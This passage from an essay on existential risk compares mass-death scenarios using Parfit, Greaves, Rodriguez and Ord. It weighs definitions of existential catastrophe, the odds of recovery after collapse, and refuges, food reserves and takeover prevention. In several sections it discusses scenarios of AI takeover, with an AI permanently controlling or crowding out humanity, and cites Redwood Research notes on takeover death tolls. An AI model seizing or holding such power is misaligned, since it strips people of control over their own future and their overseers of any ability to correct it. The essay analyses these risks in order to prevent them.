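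People with person-affecting views object for another reason. On a simple version, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so failing to create future people harms nobody. The war that kills 99% of people is then 99 times as bad as going on to extinction by killing the remaining 1%, because it kills 99 times as many people. Ord suggests that even those who give no weight to creating future people would want to prevent a collapse. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, replies that Ord overstates this. Some people think we have reason to prevent miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, and how bad they would consider a collapse depends on what they expect life to be like afterward.

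Another objection is that the comparison makes billions of deaths look minor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of risks separated existential risks from "global endurable" ones, which cause mass suffering without ending humanity or permanently curtailing its future. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Parfit said that a war that killed 99% of people would be worse than peace, and his argument doesn't imply that 8 billion deaths are a small loss. But classifications influence budgets, and an agency that funded only work on existential risks might ignore a famine that killed half of humanity.

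*Democratising Risk* warns of "response risk", the possibility that existential risk researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good. It urges them to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly. For a survivor estimate, this means reporting the death toll separately from any judgment about the long-term future, so that people who reject Parfit's premises can still use the figures.

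### What the definitions include

Greaves shows that extinction is neither sufficient nor necessary for an existential catastrophe. It isn't sufficient because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, and an extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any useful sense. Humans might also evolve into another species, or give way to other beings with equally rich lives. Greaves adds that an AI takeover that ended humanity need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created huge numbers of beings with good lives. This follows if what matters is the total good in the future, regardless of which species enjoys it, though many people would find little consolation in that.

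A disaster can be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, because other outcomes could be nearly as bad. Greaves's examples are a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level forever, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently reduces the Earth's carrying capacity. According to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe.

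Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves thinks the word "potential" causes trouble. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a global dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is still available, yet the takeover was plainly a catastrophe. She therefore prefers a definition based on expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and then added up. In simplified form, a disaster is existential if it permanently causes:

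Loss of expected value ÷ Loss from immediate, painless extinction > α

Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%. In terms of Parfit's comparison, the left side is roughly 1 − r. A disaster is therefore existential if it leaves less than 10% of the future's expected value on the strict standard, or less than 50% on the looser one. A disaster that left 30% would be existential only on the looser standard, so two analysts could classify it differently even if they agreed about every fact.

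### Three outcomes compared

The three outcomes below show how little the number of survivors can reveal.

| Outcome | Share of today's population alive | What the verdict mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 free survivors | 0.01% | Whether they last and rebuild |
| 500 million farmers who never rebuild | 6% | How long industrial civilization would have lasted |
| 8 billion people under permanent AI control | 98% | How the AI treats people and uses everything else |

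Rodriguez considers it fairly unlikely that the 800,000 survivors would go extinct within a generation. If they have a 70% chance of eventually rebuilding, and the rebuilt world has a future 80% as good as ours, then r is 56%, and the disaster does not meet Greaves's definition on either standard, despite killing more than 8 billion people. If the chance of rebuilding is 50%, r falls to 40% and the disaster counts as existential on the looser standard.

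The 500 million farmers, the same number as in the illustrative case, are in no immediate danger of dying out. But if their population stays at that level for as long as it would otherwise have stayed at 8.2 billion, about 94% of future lives never happen. That loss is large enough to make the disaster an existential catastrophe by both standards. People who mainly value science and the arts might put the loss even higher.

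This verdict assumes that modern civilization has a long future. If it had only another 600 years, the farmers would match its total years of human life in about 10,000 years and then exceed it. A pessimist about technology who counts only total years of life could therefore see the collapse as a long-run gain. An optimist could require much more than survival on Earth. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a forum essay, measures success by whether humanity becomes lastingly interstellar. It treats the difference between becoming interstellar and surviving on Earth for some 600 million years as much greater than the difference between surviving that long and dying out in the next few decades.

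On that measure, the 8 billion people under AI control may have lost the most of the three groups. Greenblatt estimates that sparing them might take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use. The AI would decide what happened to the rest. The 800,000 free survivors have very little, but their descendants could in principle still have all of those resources. However, if people under AI control live well and most of the future's value lies in lives on Earth, r could be close to 100%, and the takeover wouldn't be existential.

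Survivors might not know whether a catastrophe was existential. Greaves describes a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent and keeps this secret, so a resistance movement never stops hoping. She thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people discover that the regime cannot fall. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe by what an event causes, not by what it reveals.

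Philosophers considered a similar choice during the Cold War. McMahan (1986) discussed an argument that nuclear war would be a greater evil for future generations than Soviet domination, and defended its central assumption that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance. The same reasoning might favour 8 billion people living under AI control over a war that risked killing everyone. However, Soviet rule ended in 1991, whereas an AI doesn't grow old or face a succession crisis, so people would have much less hope of outlasting it.

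### How a collapse could become permanent

Survivors could fail to recover, recover with worse institutions, or suffer another disaster before they had rebuilt. An analyst can combine these possibilities:

r = P(they last) × P(they rebuild) × quality of the rebuilt future

Quality is the value of the rebuilt world's future as a share of ours. With a 90% chance of lasting, a 90% chance of rebuilding and a quality of 70%, r is about 57%. None of these inputs is alarming alone, but the combined loss is more than 40% of the future's expected value.

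Most researchers who have studied the question expect recovery. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video that summarizes a chapter by MacAskill, points out that 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC. They would have tools, buildings and written knowledge that people then lacked. The video concludes that humanity would probably industrialize again, though it could take centuries and would be much harder without accessible coal.

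There is some historical evidence that populations can recover from severe losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but the population recovered within about two centuries. *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) argues that plagues on this scale changed the fortunes of empires without causing a continent-wide collapse. In Hiroshima, water pumps and a limited rail service were working again within days of the atomic bombing, and the population returned to its earlier level within a decade.

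These examples are limited evidence that humanity would recover from a global catastrophe. The rest of Japan could send people and supplies to Hiroshima, and medieval Europe didn't depend on distant factories. A Happier World acknowledges that no known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population. Recovery can also be slow. Rome took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak population.

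Rodriguez's study of collapse left out slow routes to extinction, but she later discussed them in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humans have existed in one form or another for 100,000 to a million years. If the average time to a natural extinction were that long, the risk of one during 2,000 years of recovery would be only about 0.2–2%. This estimate excludes the risks from leftover weapons and any surviving AI, which could be far more dangerous than volcanoes or asteroids.

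Survivors could also lose skills. Rodriguez mentioned a group of Tasmanians who apparently lost the ability to make fire, and Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats and became stranded. When few people learn a craft, the best pupil may be worse than the teacher, and the loss builds up over generations. She thought rare but essential knowledge would be reasonably safe if 99% of people died, since many trained chemists would still be alive, but much less safe if 99.99% died.

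Rebuilding the technology would not guarantee a good future. In a comment on A Happier World's video, the researcher Haydn Belfield wrote that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. For example, a warlord's descendants might rebuild power stations but not hold elections. They would face the same decisions about AI and engineered pathogens as we do, perhaps with less scientific openness and more fear of their neighbours.

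*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* makes the broadest criticism of the optimists. It finds a fairly large literature on whether civilization would recover, but almost nothing on whether a recovered civilization would go on to flourish. People seem to assume that humanity can repeat what it has done once as often as necessary. The essay compares using resources to picking fruit. Each civilization takes what is easiest to reach, so the next needs taller ladders and has less to build them with.

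One reader replied that the comparison mainly shows why recovery is hard, and that a society that had rebuilt the ladders would be fine. The author agreed that the comparison was imperfect but still argued that progress beyond today's level could be harder the second time, particularly once people ran out of old knowledge to copy. That seems plausible for fuels but much less plausible for metals, which survivors could reuse.

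The essay measures the loss from a catastrophe as a share of the loss from extinction, which equals 1 − r. In the discussion, the author suggested a 1–2% annual risk of a non-extinction catastrophe and a drop of at least 10% in the chance of flourishing. Over 10 to 20 years, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 10–33%. With a 10% drop, the expected loss would equal that from a 1–3% chance of extinction. This is a serious risk if the inputs are right, but the author chose them by hand, and the same reader doubted that smaller catastrophes matter nearly as much as extinction.

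### Refuges, food or prevention

Governments and charities can prepare for a catastrophe or try to prevent one. Refuges, such as bunkers or islands, protect a small number of people. Food reserves and resilient foods protect far more people, but only against hunger. The value of these measures, and of preventing an AI takeover, depends on the type of disaster.

| Scenario | Refuges | Food reserves and resilient foods | Preventing takeover |
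|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism among humans | Most useful against a pathogen | Could save billions of people | Little direct effect |
| Failed bid for power by AI | Useful if the AI can't find or reach them | Very useful, but resilient foods need working factories | Removes the cause |
| AI stays in control | Little use against an AI that searches | Useful only if the AI lets people keep the food | By far the most useful |
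| AI-run industry crowds people out | Delay the harm at best | Run out while farmland keeps shrinking | Not enough without limits on building |

A refuge for 10,000 people would hardly change an estimate of survivors, but it would matter enormously if everyone else died, because its occupants could be the only people left. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that one surviving group of about 300 people could be enough to rebuild the species. The threshold in her written study was far higher, at 8,000 to 80,000 survivors, but those people would be scattered and unprepared, while a refuge could have seeds, tools, doctors and a plan.

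The case for refuges is therefore strongest for people who accept Parfit's ranking, but even they may find better options. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.38% from AI. If refuges halved the pathogen risk, they would remove 0.005 percentage points. AI safety work would achieve the same reduction by lowering the AI risk from 0.38% to 0.375%. Refuges might still be worth building, since they could be much cheaper and nobody knows how much a given safety project reduces the risk.

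Food reserves appeal to a wider range of moral views, because they save people who are already alive. They may also prevent a famine from turning into a collapse. But feeding the 6.56 billion people who survive the attack in the illustrative case would take about 1.3 billion tonnes of grain a year, at 1,911 kilocalories per person a day and about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram. That is a little under half of the world's annual cereal harvest. Buying that much grain quickly would push up food prices and could leave poor people hungry now, which is an example of response risk. Governments would therefore have to build up the stores slowly.

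Rodriguez said in the interview that if 4 billion survivors shared out the world's existing grain, it might last only a week or two, although her own study had allowed for months. A reserve would do little to feed people through ten years of darkness unless they started producing resilient foods before it ran out. Storing the grain near cities would reduce the need to transport it.

Preventing an AI takeover has an advantage over bunkers and warehouses in the scenarios where survivors would be least able to help themselves. If an AI controls the land and can search for people, neither a bunker nor a warehouse offers much security. Prevention also protects both people and humanity's future, whereas a refuge at best preserves a chance of recovery. But preventing a takeover does much less about a nuclear war that humans start, so it can't replace the other measures.

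In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that moderate disagreements about the death toll should seldom change what people do. He thinks that on typical worldviews it shouldn't matter much whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 10% or 90%. Humans would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much worse.

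This is convincing for anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future. If a takeover destroys most of the future's value even when everyone lives, the death toll adds relatively little to the case for preventing it. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a 90% death toll means 5.3 billion more deaths than a 25% toll and makes prevention 3.6 times as valuable. But the 2 billion deaths at 25% would already justify a very large effort, so the two estimates may still lead to the same policy.

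The death toll matters more when evaluating measures that save lives without stopping a takeover. Redwood Research's notes mention that such measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts. Pandemic protection is an obvious candidate, and it would also help against human terrorists.

Whether a disaster counts as an existential catastrophe matters most when the defence against it would itself kill people. Suppose a government could stop an AI takeover only by shutting down electricity grids, and expected the resulting famine to kill 4 billion people. If it cared only about people now alive, it should leave the grids on if it expected the takeover to kill 25% of humanity, or about 2 billion people, and shut them down if it expected 90%, or 7.4 billion. A government that gave great weight to future generations might shut down the grids in both cases, provided it was confident the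 survivors of the famine would recover.
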